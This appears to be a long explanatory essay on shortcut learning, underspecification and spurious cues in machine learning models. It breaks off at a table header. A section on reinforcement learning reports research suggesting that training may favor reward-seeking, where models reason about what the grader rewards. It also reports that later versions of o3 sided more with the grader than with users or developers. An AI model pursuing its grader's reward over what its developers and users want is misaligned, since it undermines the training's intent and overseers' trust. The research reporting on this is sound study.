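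Some of the successes did come from shortcuts. Given the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. This was correct, but the question was which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle, the new odd one out. The original options broke a standard rule of test writing, that all options should be of the same kind.

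### How far to trust the written reasoning

The kitchen example is persuasive because the answer changed when the researchers changed the cue. For most of the other strategies, the only evidence is what the models wrote, which may not be how they reached their answers. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. The models usually chose the same option with and without written reasoning. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify the option a model had chosen from its written reasoning. When the researchers tampered with the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right answer or inserting "banana", the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

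An explanation invented after the choice would also pass the second check. The first check even gives some reason for suspicion, since a model that chooses the same option without writing anything may not need the steps it writes down. The third check is more useful, but a model that mentions a banana among scientific terms might still leave out a subtler cue. Balepur and colleagues call the traces soft evidence, which is about right. The traces can suggest which cues to test, but editing the options is a better way to test them.

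### Using the question when it is there

A model that can answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone may still use the question when it is given. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested this with a set of 820 questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the questions can't do better than chance.

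The researchers compared how 12 models ranked on these pairs and on the original benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many examples the prompt contained, so about 62 or 63 of the 66 pairs of models kept the same order. No model owed its high rank mainly to exploiting the options. But the rankings would also have stayed the same if every model had relied on the options to a similar extent, so this result can't show that none of them did.

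The gap between a model's scores with and without the question is a rough measure of how much its score depends on the question. In the study of 12 reasoning models, this gap was wide on ARC and MMLU, so the options alone could not account for the full scores. On SuperGPQA, three models had only a small gap when they answered without reasoning, but it widened noticeably when they reasoned first.

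### Describing images that aren't there

Models that take both images and text often fill in a missing image without saying so. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 200 questions about images they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. Their descriptions included license plate numbers and medical diagnoses, and their written reasoning looked the same as it did for real images.

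Four leading models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. This ratio overstates how much the text reveals, because guessing alone gets some answers right. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is usually 80% accurate would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random. A benchmark of questions about chest X-rays provides stronger evidence. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on its public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, this model beat all the leading models that were given the X-rays and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

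In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) explain this behavior the same way as guessing a missing question. A model without an image answers as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question. People tend to collect and ask about medical images that show something wrong, so the inferred image usually shows disease. This fits Asadi and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Pro, when asked about nonexistent scans, diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal results.

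Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores the image does worse on the training objective than the best model that uses it by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V the image, Q the question, and H the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the question alone gives no hint, the image is worth 1 bit of information. If the wording already makes one answer 95% likely, the image is worth only 0.29 bits, so the model has much less to gain from learning to use it. Training data also rarely include missing or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn what to do with them.

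Guessing the likely answer from a question's wording can be legitimate, but reporting the guess as an observation is a mistake. If a doctor suspects a fracture and asks what type the X-ray shows, the answer could repeat that suspicion as if it were a finding.

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline instead. They first taught the models to match questions with images. They then showed them each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind, and trained them to answer only with the right image. Across ten models, the rate at which they treated a blank or wrong image as valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Like training models to refuse harmful requests, this training caused some unnecessary refusals. One model declined to answer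 for about 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the training run.

### Images that contradict expectations

It is harder to establish whether models ignore an image they do have. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) classify an answer as a likely mirage if the model gives the same answer in similar words without the image. They found that a model's internal activations partly reveal which answers fall into this class. But a model can also use the image to confirm a guess that was already correct, and its answer would then be the same with or without the image.

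A more decisive test uses images in which the expected answer is wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. Five leading models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly but averaged 17% accuracy when counting features in the altered ones. About 76% of their answers matched what one would expect without looking closely.

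*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller but still large effect in 16 newer models, using 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people's hardly changed (98.9% and 97.5%). In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual count. They were still using the images to some extent. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so they must have recognized the parrot in the picture and then relied on what they had learned about parrots.

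Trusting the usual count can be reasonable. Suppose one bird photograph in 10,000 shows three legs, and a model is 99 times as likely to detect a third leg when there is one as when there isn't. If the model detects a third leg, the odds that the photograph shows three are still about 1 to 100, so "two" is the better answer. If someone then warns the model that some images are altered, and it takes this to mean that one in ten shows three legs, the odds become 11 to 1, and it should answer "three".

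When Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models such a warning, accuracy on the altered images rose only to 53.8%. Poor perception could be part of the reason, since a model that can't clearly detect the extra leg has little else to rely on but the usual count. But the models' internal activations contained some of the information needed for the right answer, so the models were also failing to use evidence they had.

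### What the benchmark still measures

Whether success on a partial-input test undermines a benchmark depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. ARC tests school science, and a model that infers the missing question and then answers it is using school science. A chest X-ray benchmark tests the reading of X-rays, so a model that does well without seeing them has not shown that it can read them, however good its inferences are.

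Many image and video benchmarks contain questions that models can answer without seeing the image or video. *MMGist* (2026) reports that without the images, models correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a diagram benchmark, and 51.2% of those in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some questions gave away the answer in their wording, and others required only general knowledge. According to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), models can answer about half of the questions in widely used video benchmarks from the text alone.

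One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. *DatBench* (2026) used 27 models to identify them. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only 23% to 26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

This method also deletes good questions, because models sometimes guess correctly by luck. MicroVQA, one of the three benchmarks, has questions about microscope images with up to five options. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of five-option questions. The remaining questions are also skewed toward ones with wording that misleads the models. GPT-5.1 had answered all of them incorrectly without the images, and with the images it scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It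 probably still followed the misleading wording when given the images.

Screening can also miss questions that models can answer without the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it was less accurate than when they simply left the image out. Benchmark designers who screen by asking models to guess will therefore underestimate how many of these questions there are.

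Publishing partial-input scores beside the full ones makes deleting anything unnecessary. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, tests models both without the image and without the question. Pairing questions is even more informative. If the same question has different answers for two images, a model must use the images to get both right.

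## Why training data leave the choice of cue open

Ordinary training data contain few conflicts between cues, and sometimes none, unlike the paired questions that force a model to use an image. When two cues agree on every example, a model can get every example right by relying on either one, so the data give no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Two rules for the same plums

Suppose a fruit grower trains a classifier to recognize ripe plums. Every ripe plum in the training data is soft and dark, and every unripe one is firm and pale. One possible rule goes by softness and another by color:

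| Plum | Label in the training data | Softness rule | Color rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft and dark | Ripe | Ripe | Ripe |
| Firm and pale | Unripe | Unripe | Unripe |
| Soft and pale | No examples | Ripe | Unripe |
| Firm and dark | No examples | Unripe | Ripe |

The rules give different answers only for plums that the training data don't contain. Ordinary test data can't expose the difference, because they are a random sample of the same plums. If the grower later plants a variety that stays yellow when ripe, the softness rule will still work and the color rule will fail. The reverse will happen with a variety that stays firm when ripe.

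Both rules predict the training labels perfectly, so each plum has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a million plums don't change the odds between the rules. A single soft, pale plum would be more informative because the rules disagree about it. If 5% of labels are wrong, a "ripe" label on that plum favors the softness rule by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1.

Other rules fit too, such as requiring both cues or accepting either. With k yes-or-no cues that always agree, the training data cover two of the 2^k combinations, and a rule can give either label to each of the others. The number of rules that fit perfectly is therefore

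2^(2^k − 2)

which is 4 for two cues, 64 for three and more than a billion for five.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples is predicting eye pressure from genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters, and researchers usually keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors that differed in which variants they kept. All did about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank, but their performance on other participants varied much more. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the predictor that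 did best on the British group would hardly improve predictions for the others.

Knowledge from outside the data can sometimes settle the choice. Early in an epidemic, in a standard model, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. The two forecasts match at first, but infections peak at 23% of the population when D is 5 and at 40% when D is 10. Epidemiologists need other evidence to choose between them, such as how long patients remain infectious.

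### Retraining with a different random seed

Nobody can list all the rules that a large network might have learned. D'Amour and colleagues instead sample a few of them:

1. Train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values.
2. Check that the copies are about equally accurate on held-out data.
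3. Compare the copies on stress tests, which use data altered or chosen to show which cues a model relies on.

They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also gave further training on ImageNet to 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. They stress-tested the copies on ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, and on damaged versions of the ImageNet test images. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

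| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the copies of ResNet-50 varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on normal ones. On a test of 50,000 images, chance alone would produce a spread of only about 0.2 points. Accuracy on normal images did not reliably predict which copies would do well on damaged ones.

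Still, the seed explains only a small part of the failure, most of which was common to all 50 copies. The average copy lost 56 points under pixelation, and a copy one standard deviation above average still lost about 54.

The seed mattered more in a test of gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, from scratch five times, then trained each version further with 20 different seeds on each of two tasks, one of which was rating how similar two sentences are. For a range of professions, they measured how much closer a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They then correlated these differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although the models' agreement with human similarity ratings ranged only from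 0.87 to 0.90.

The other task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The sentences contained enough information to identify the right person without relying on a stereotype. A developer who trained a single copy could not have told from its accuracy how much it relied on gender.

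### Varied failures and uniform ones

Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink. That model will do badly on patients no doctor has examined yet. Retraining with another seed shouldn't help, because every accurate copy will use the ink. But if copies with the same held-out accuracy fail in different ways, the data can't have required the failure.

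Differences between copies can also be due to chance when a stress test is small. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on patients with different skin types. For one type, the copies varied so much that chance alone would produce that much variation only 3% of the time. But they tested four types, and the probability of at least one such result by chance is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. Their evidence is better for ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease, which varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than the smaller number of photographs could easily explain.

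When all copies of a network fail in the same way, the failure is harder to interpret than when they fail differently. The copies share a design and a training method, which may lead them all to the same cue even if another would have worked equally well. A more direct check is to train a model without the suspect cue and see whether its held-out accuracy falls. Accuracy fell sharply for Tanaka and colleagues' algorithm-selection model, which indicates a real conflict between accuracy and avoiding the cue. If accuracy had stayed the same, the data would have left the choice of cue open.

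The less the training signal determines, the more the random seed can matter. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order and let it choose its own reward for each answer. The 60 copies all ended up somewhat different. Before training, the model always identified as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterward, one copy identified as Llama-3 and another as the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and few developers would let a model grade its own answers without any criteria.

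### Simple rules win

If the data don't decide between two cues, the choice must depend on the network or its training. One influence is a preference for simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with artificial datasets in which several cues each determined the class but differed in complexity. A single threshold on the simplest cue separated the classes. For more complex cues, the classes alternated across five or seven bands of values.

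The researchers trained three kinds of network and then scrambled some of the cues so that they no longer matched the class. Scrambling the simplest cue reduced every network's score to 0.5, which is chance. Every score stayed at 1.0 when all the complex cues were scrambled at once, so the networks had ignored those cues completely. Adding more of them made no difference.

The networks could learn the banded cues. In a dataset where the simplest cue had five bands and the others had seven, they relied entirely on the five-band cue, a kind they had not used when a single cut was enough. Because every network relied on the same cue, retraining with new seeds would have shown no variation, even though the data left the choice of cue open.

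These datasets are far tidier than real ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies used partly artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as a single feature in an ordinary photograph. They rigorously define simplicity bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer, the simplest kind that can learn more than a weighted sum of its inputs. A preference for simple rules is not in itself a defect. In the plum example, nothing makes the more complicated rule more likely to be right.

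### A shortcut with memorized exceptions

Simplicity matters most when cues predict the label equally well, but a model can rely on a shortcut even when another cue predicts the label better. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes an experiment in which one cue always matched the label and a larger one, the shortcut, matched it only most of the time. The training examples where the shortcut was wrong should have ruled it out, but the model used it for most examples and memorized the exceptions. The model's training error was almost zero, but it did worse than chance on test data where the shortcut's relationship to the label was reversed.

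The researchers attribute this to the margin, the distance between the boundary a classifier draws and the training example nearest to it. Standard training of a simple linear classifier tends toward the boundary with the largest margin. Finding that boundary is equivalent to finding the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that still give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction.

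A small example shows why that can favor a shortcut. Let the score be

w₁ × shortcut + w₂ × stable cue + w₃ × accidental detail

and let a positive score mean "yes". The stable cue is always +1 for yes and −1 for no. The shortcut is usually +10 for yes and −10 for no, but in one leftover example the answer is yes and the shortcut is −10. That example also has an accidental detail, such as an odd speck in the picture, with a value of 10. The detail is 0 everywhere else.

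| Rule | w₁, w₂, w₃ | Score on ordinary "yes" examples | Score on the leftover example | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cue only | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut plus memorized exception | 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

Both rules classify every training example correctly, but the shortcut rule needs much smaller weights and so has the larger margin. The shortcut rule gives the wrong answer on a new example where the shortcut is wrong and the speck is missing. Its larger margin comes from the size of the shortcut's values. If those values were +1 and −1, the shortcut would need a weight of 1, and the rule's squared weights would add up to 1.04, slightly more than for the rule that uses the stable cue.

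A few examples in which the cues conflict may not settle which cue a model uses. They rule out relying on the shortcut alone, but a flexible model can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. Memorizing them becomes harder than using the stable cue only when the conflicting examples are varied.

### How available a cue is

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how well it predicts the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. A cue's size is one aspect of its availability. The researchers varied the two properties independently in artificial data and found that networks could rely on a more available cue over a more predictive one. In ordinary photographs, too, standard networks relied on background and other incidental features more than those features' predictive value justified.

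They also proved that this bias is inevitable in a simple network whose units output zero for negative inputs, but absent in a linear one. The linear result can't hold for every kind of linear training, because the model in the speck example is linear and still favors the larger cue.

A cue's availability and its predictivity are hard to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability from a mathematical approximation of how networks learn. The estimate rose as the researchers made the shortcut match the true label more often, so part of a cue's availability came from its predictivity. A low estimate also does not prove that a cue will go unused, because the method could not detect the shortcut that the network learned later when a dataset of land birds and water birds contained more than one.

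### The coin at the end of the level

A program that acts can learn the wrong goal for the same reasons that a classifier learns the wrong cue. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, and training makes the ones that earn a numerical reward more likely. The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and running to the end always earned the same reward.

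When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, but it had learned the wrong goal. In further experiments, they placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. The more often they did so, the more often the agent learned to pursue the coin.

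*Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 paper that repeated the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. Separating the coin from the wall over this modest range was enough, perhaps because an agent can't easily memorize thousands of generated levels.

In *CoinRun* (2023), a different agent continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved, without reward information, and reportedly learned the right goal. Playing those levels can show that the coin and the wall are separate but not which one the designers care about, so the learning method must have supplied that preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient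 features as one influence on what the agents pursued there, which suggests that how easily a feature can be extracted affects goals as well as labels.

### Following hints that are often wrong

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found a similar effect in a small language model. They rewarded it for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with a hint that someone else had suggested one of the four options. The reward did not depend on whether the model followed the hint. The model had to reply with a single letter, so it could not write out its working.

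After training with hints that were right half the time or more, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Doing the arithmetic would have earned the full reward, but the hint was much easier to use. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is also correct twice as often as a random guess.

Soubki and colleagues describe the process with an equation from evolutionary biology:

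change in the share of answers with a trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, ω is the factor by which one round of training changes the answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much s and ω rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's answers follow the hint, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 30% of the rest. If a round of training makes every correct answer 1.1 times as probable and every wrong one about 0.92 times, the share that follow the hint rises from 50% to 51.4%. Training strengthens the habit without rewarding it directly. The equation closely matched the changes the researchers measured, but it does not predict whether a habit will be harmful once the hints become less reliable.

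### What more varied training favors

Training on varied levels corrected the coin agent's behavior by separating the coin from the wall, but varied training may also have a less welcome effect. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning.

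Part of the reason is how much practice each strategy gets. Suppose developers can run 10,000 training attempts. If they divide the attempts equally among ten tasks, each task gets 1,000, enough to develop a good habit for that task. With 1,000 tasks, each gets only ten. A strategy that transfers fully between tasks gets 10,000 attempts' worth of practice in both cases.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, works through this idea in a toy model where each attempt either involves reasoning about the reward or relies on a habit specific to the task. With enough different tasks, reward-seeking could start out rare and still dominate if it earned more reward than the habits on average and carried over between tasks at least as well. The post presents these two conditions as assumptions to test, and the model leaves out plausible complications, such as good habits also making reward-seeking more effective.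 A commenter noted that arithmetic carries over between tasks too, without being reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favor general competence just as much.

The argument is still a serious problem for the idea that a stable cue is the intended one. Requiring a cue to predict equally well in every training setting would exclude the wall in CoinRun once the coins had moved, but it would not exclude what the grader (the program or model that assigns the reward) will reward. That cue predicts the reward in every environment by definition, while what the developers want predicts it only where the grader is accurate. The training data can't distinguish the two cues where they agree, just as they couldn't distinguish softness from color in the plums. Where the cues disagree, the reward follows the grader, so adding more environments with the same kind of grader can never favor what the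 developers want.

A model may still not learn to reason about its grader, because doing the task may be simpler. To test this, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, a conflict that training lacks. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a single course project and doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't push every model toward its grader.

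## When penalizing reliance on few cues makes generalization worse

When training data don't determine which cue a model should use, developers can penalize the model for relying on a suspect cue or on too small a part of its input. Such penalties often improve results for groups where the cue is misleading, but they can also make the model ignore useful evidence or rely on a worse cue.

### What the penalties act on

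The simplest penalty is to delete the cue, for example by replacing every name in a text with a blank. Developers can also edit the cue at random so that it no longer predicts the answer, or erase it from the network's internal representation.

Another approach changes how much each training example counts. The developer first trains a weak model that can use little except the suspect cue, such as one that sees only the hypothesis in an inference task. The developer then trains the main model with less weight on the examples the weak model gets right, so the main model learns mostly from examples that the cue can't solve.

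Adversarial training changes each input, within set limits, in the way that most increases the model's error. Developers can also have people mark the relevant region of an image, such as the lungs in an X-ray, and penalize the model during training whenever pixels outside that region influence its output.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) automatically identifies features to penalize by looking for those shared by images that belong to different classes but receive the same label from the model. It then retrains the network's last layer so that those features alone no longer lead to that label.

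None of these penalties measures whether a cue is stable. Input dropout comes closest to penalizing sparsity itself, and it made ResNet18 less accurate on new photographs. The others depend on a person or procedure choosing the right target.

### Deleting a cue that adds no information

Even a cue that tells a model nothing new can be worth keeping. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with an example small enough to solve by hand. The answer y depends on two features, and the spurious cue s is a different combination of the same two:

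y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + a·z₂

Suppose y is the price of a house, z₁ its floor area, z₂ the size of its garden and s the tax office's valuation, each measured as a difference from its average. The floor area and garden size determine the valuation, so once we know them, the valuation adds no information about the price.

The only training example is a large house with an average garden: z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. Like much standard training, Khani and Liang's model chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, it gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, because nothing in the data calls for more. With s, it can divide the work and give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

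z₁ + s = 2z₁ + a·z₂

The training data included no unusual gardens, yet the model now implicitly gives gardens a weight of a. The true weight is 2, so the error in the weight is |a − 2| with the cue and 2 without it. Deleting the cue therefore raises the error whenever a is between 0 and 4.

An average house with a large garden, z = (0, 1), shows both possibilities. Its correct value is 2.

| Value of a | Prediction without s | Prediction with s | Squared error without s | Squared error with s |
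|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 9 |

If gardens raise the tax valuation, the valuation is a helpful hint about something the training data don't cover. If gardens lower it, the hint is misleading, and the model does better without it.

### The general condition, and why balancing isn't enough

Khani and Liang prove exactly when deleting the cue hurts in a linear model of this kind, with more features than training examples and no noise. The condition depends on which weight on the cue would best predict the answer for the features, or combinations of features, that the training data don't cover, counting each by how much it varies in the test data. Deleting the cue raises the error if the model's actual weight on it is between zero and twice that best weight. In the house example, the actual weight is 1 and the best weight is 2/a, so deletion again hurts when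 a is between 0 and 4.

A developer can't check this condition from the training data, because it concerns what those data leave out. The effect of deleting a cue can also differ between groups. If a cue is positively correlated with the answer for gardens but negatively correlated for garages, deleting it makes predictions worse for houses with unusual gardens and better for houses with unusual garages.

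Balancing the data doesn't remove this uncertainty. Khani and Liang prove that deleting the cue can still help or hurt when it is independent of the answer in both training and testing. This happens because training sets a model's weights partly by how hard each example is to fit from the other features.

Suppose four training examples cover every combination of s = ±1 and y = ±1 once, so s does not help predict y. Each example also has one feature of its own, with a value of 1 where s and y agree and 2 where they disagree. Fitting an answer of size 1 takes a weight of 1 on a feature of value 1, but only 0.5 on a feature of value 2. The examples where s and y agree therefore need larger weights, and a positive weight on s reduces those weights more than it increases the others. The smallest weights that fit all four examples give s a weight of 3/7. That weight can improve or worsen predictions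 that depend on features missing from the training data.

### Who gains and who loses

Khani and Liang found similar effects in neural networks. They trained three versions of a small network on 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick. The first version also received a label for whether the person wore earrings, the second did not, and the third used the self-training method described below.

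| Group | Share of images | With the earrings label | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Deleting the label lowered average accuracy by one point but raised it by almost 26 points for people with earrings and no lipstick, the group that had fared worst. A developer who cares most about that group should delete the label despite the lower average. The photographs still showed the earrings, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of removing every trace of them.

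Deciding whether to remove a cue is harder with toxic comments. Khani and Liang trained a classifier on 500 comments containing words for groups of people, such as "gay" or "Chinese", and then replaced those words with a neutral marker. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the classifier treated the groups more equally. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst identity words shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8 among harmless comments, and from 70.1 to 28.4 among toxic ones. For comments with the word "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless ones but fell by 40 on toxic ones, so the classifier missed much more of the abuse aimed at gay people.

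Some of these words were real evidence, because a sentence can be an insult with one identity word and harmless with another. But the raters had also labeled some comments toxic for no good reason, such as one stating that a user was gay. Part of the accuracy was therefore lost only because the model stopped reproducing the raters' prejudice.

Self-training can recover some of what deletion loses:

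1. Train a model that uses the cue.
2. Let it label a large number of unlabeled examples.
3. Train a second model, without the cue, on the original examples and the newly labeled ones.

In the house example, the unlabeled houses have gardens of many sizes, so the second model learns to predict 2z₁ + a·z₂ without using the valuation. A falsified valuation can no longer affect its predictions, but it copies the first model's weight on garden size even when that weight is wrong, as with a = −1. On CelebA, self-training worked better than this theory predicts. It recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain for people with earrings only. On the toxic comments, it recovered about half of the loss.

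The harm in the house example comes from having too little data. In another experiment by Khani and Liang, on pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the cue shrank as the training set grew.

### When the context is the only evidence

More data doesn't help if the cue is the only evidence in the input. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for context that makes ImageNet classifiers assign a label even when the object is absent. They found 322 such cues in 233 of the 1,000 classes. For example, several classifiers labeled a bird feeder as a hummingbird, even when the only animals on it were bees.

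Their remedy, SpuFix, leaves the network as it is and corrects its scores. It splits the score for each class into components, and a person marks the ones that respond to context. SpuFix then subtracts whatever those components add to the score:

new score = old score − the sum of the marked components' positive contributions

To measure the effect, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue without the object. They calculated how often a model gave a higher probability to a real example of the class than to one of these photographs. For a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, the score rose from 0.630 to 0.763. Its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%.

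Some of the new errors were on images labeled "puck" or "balance beam" in which the standard cropping had cut out the object. Neuhaus and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy "rather positive", since the network had been right for a bad reason. That is fair if the task is to detect pucks, but if the task is to guess what a photograph is about, the hockey players are good evidence of a puck just outside the frame, and a model that ignores them has no other evidence to use. Training a model to use only a marked region would cause the same kind of error whenever the region is empty.

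SpuFix lowered accuracy only slightly, and for stronger classifiers, those with accuracy above 80%, the change was at most 0.1 points. It also helped these classifiers less, raising VOLO-D5's score from 0.882 to 0.907 and that of one large vision transformer from 0.912 to 0.914.

### Erasing more than the cue

A penalty can also remove good evidence that occurs alongside the cue. The erasing method that Joshi and colleagues used removes whatever a classifier relies on to detect the cue. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) point out that if cows usually stand on grass, their horns help to predict grass. A classifier trained to detect grass may then use the horns, so erasing information about grass also erases information about horns.

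They tested this on the language model BERT, using the double exclamation point that Joshi and colleagues had used as an irrelevant cue. They trained BERT to recognize contradictions using only sentence pairs without the exclamation points, so it had no reason to rely on them. Erasing the cue should have made no difference, but all the existing methods they tried lowered BERT's accuracy. Accuracy fell more when the exclamation points were more strongly correlated with the label in the data used for erasing. Erasing even an irrelevant cue is therefore safe only if the method can separate it from relevant ones.

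Holstege and colleagues' own method identifies the cue and the task's features at the same time and constrains them to perpendicular directions of the representation. It caused no loss in this test. In a harder test, where BERT had learned from data containing the exclamation points, it did about as well as the best existing methods. They suspect that the cue and the task had become mixed during training.

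### Penalties that shift reliance to another cue

Penalizing one of a model's shortcuts can increase its reliance on the others. In a variation on the house example, Khani and Liang gave the model two spurious cues, and it assigned each a weight of 2/3. After they deleted one, the other's weight rose to 1.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of city and country cars. In training, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. One method they tried, GroupDRO, concentrates training on whichever group of examples has the highest error. It needs cue labels to form the groups.

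| Cues labeled for GroupDRO | Usual mix of images | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
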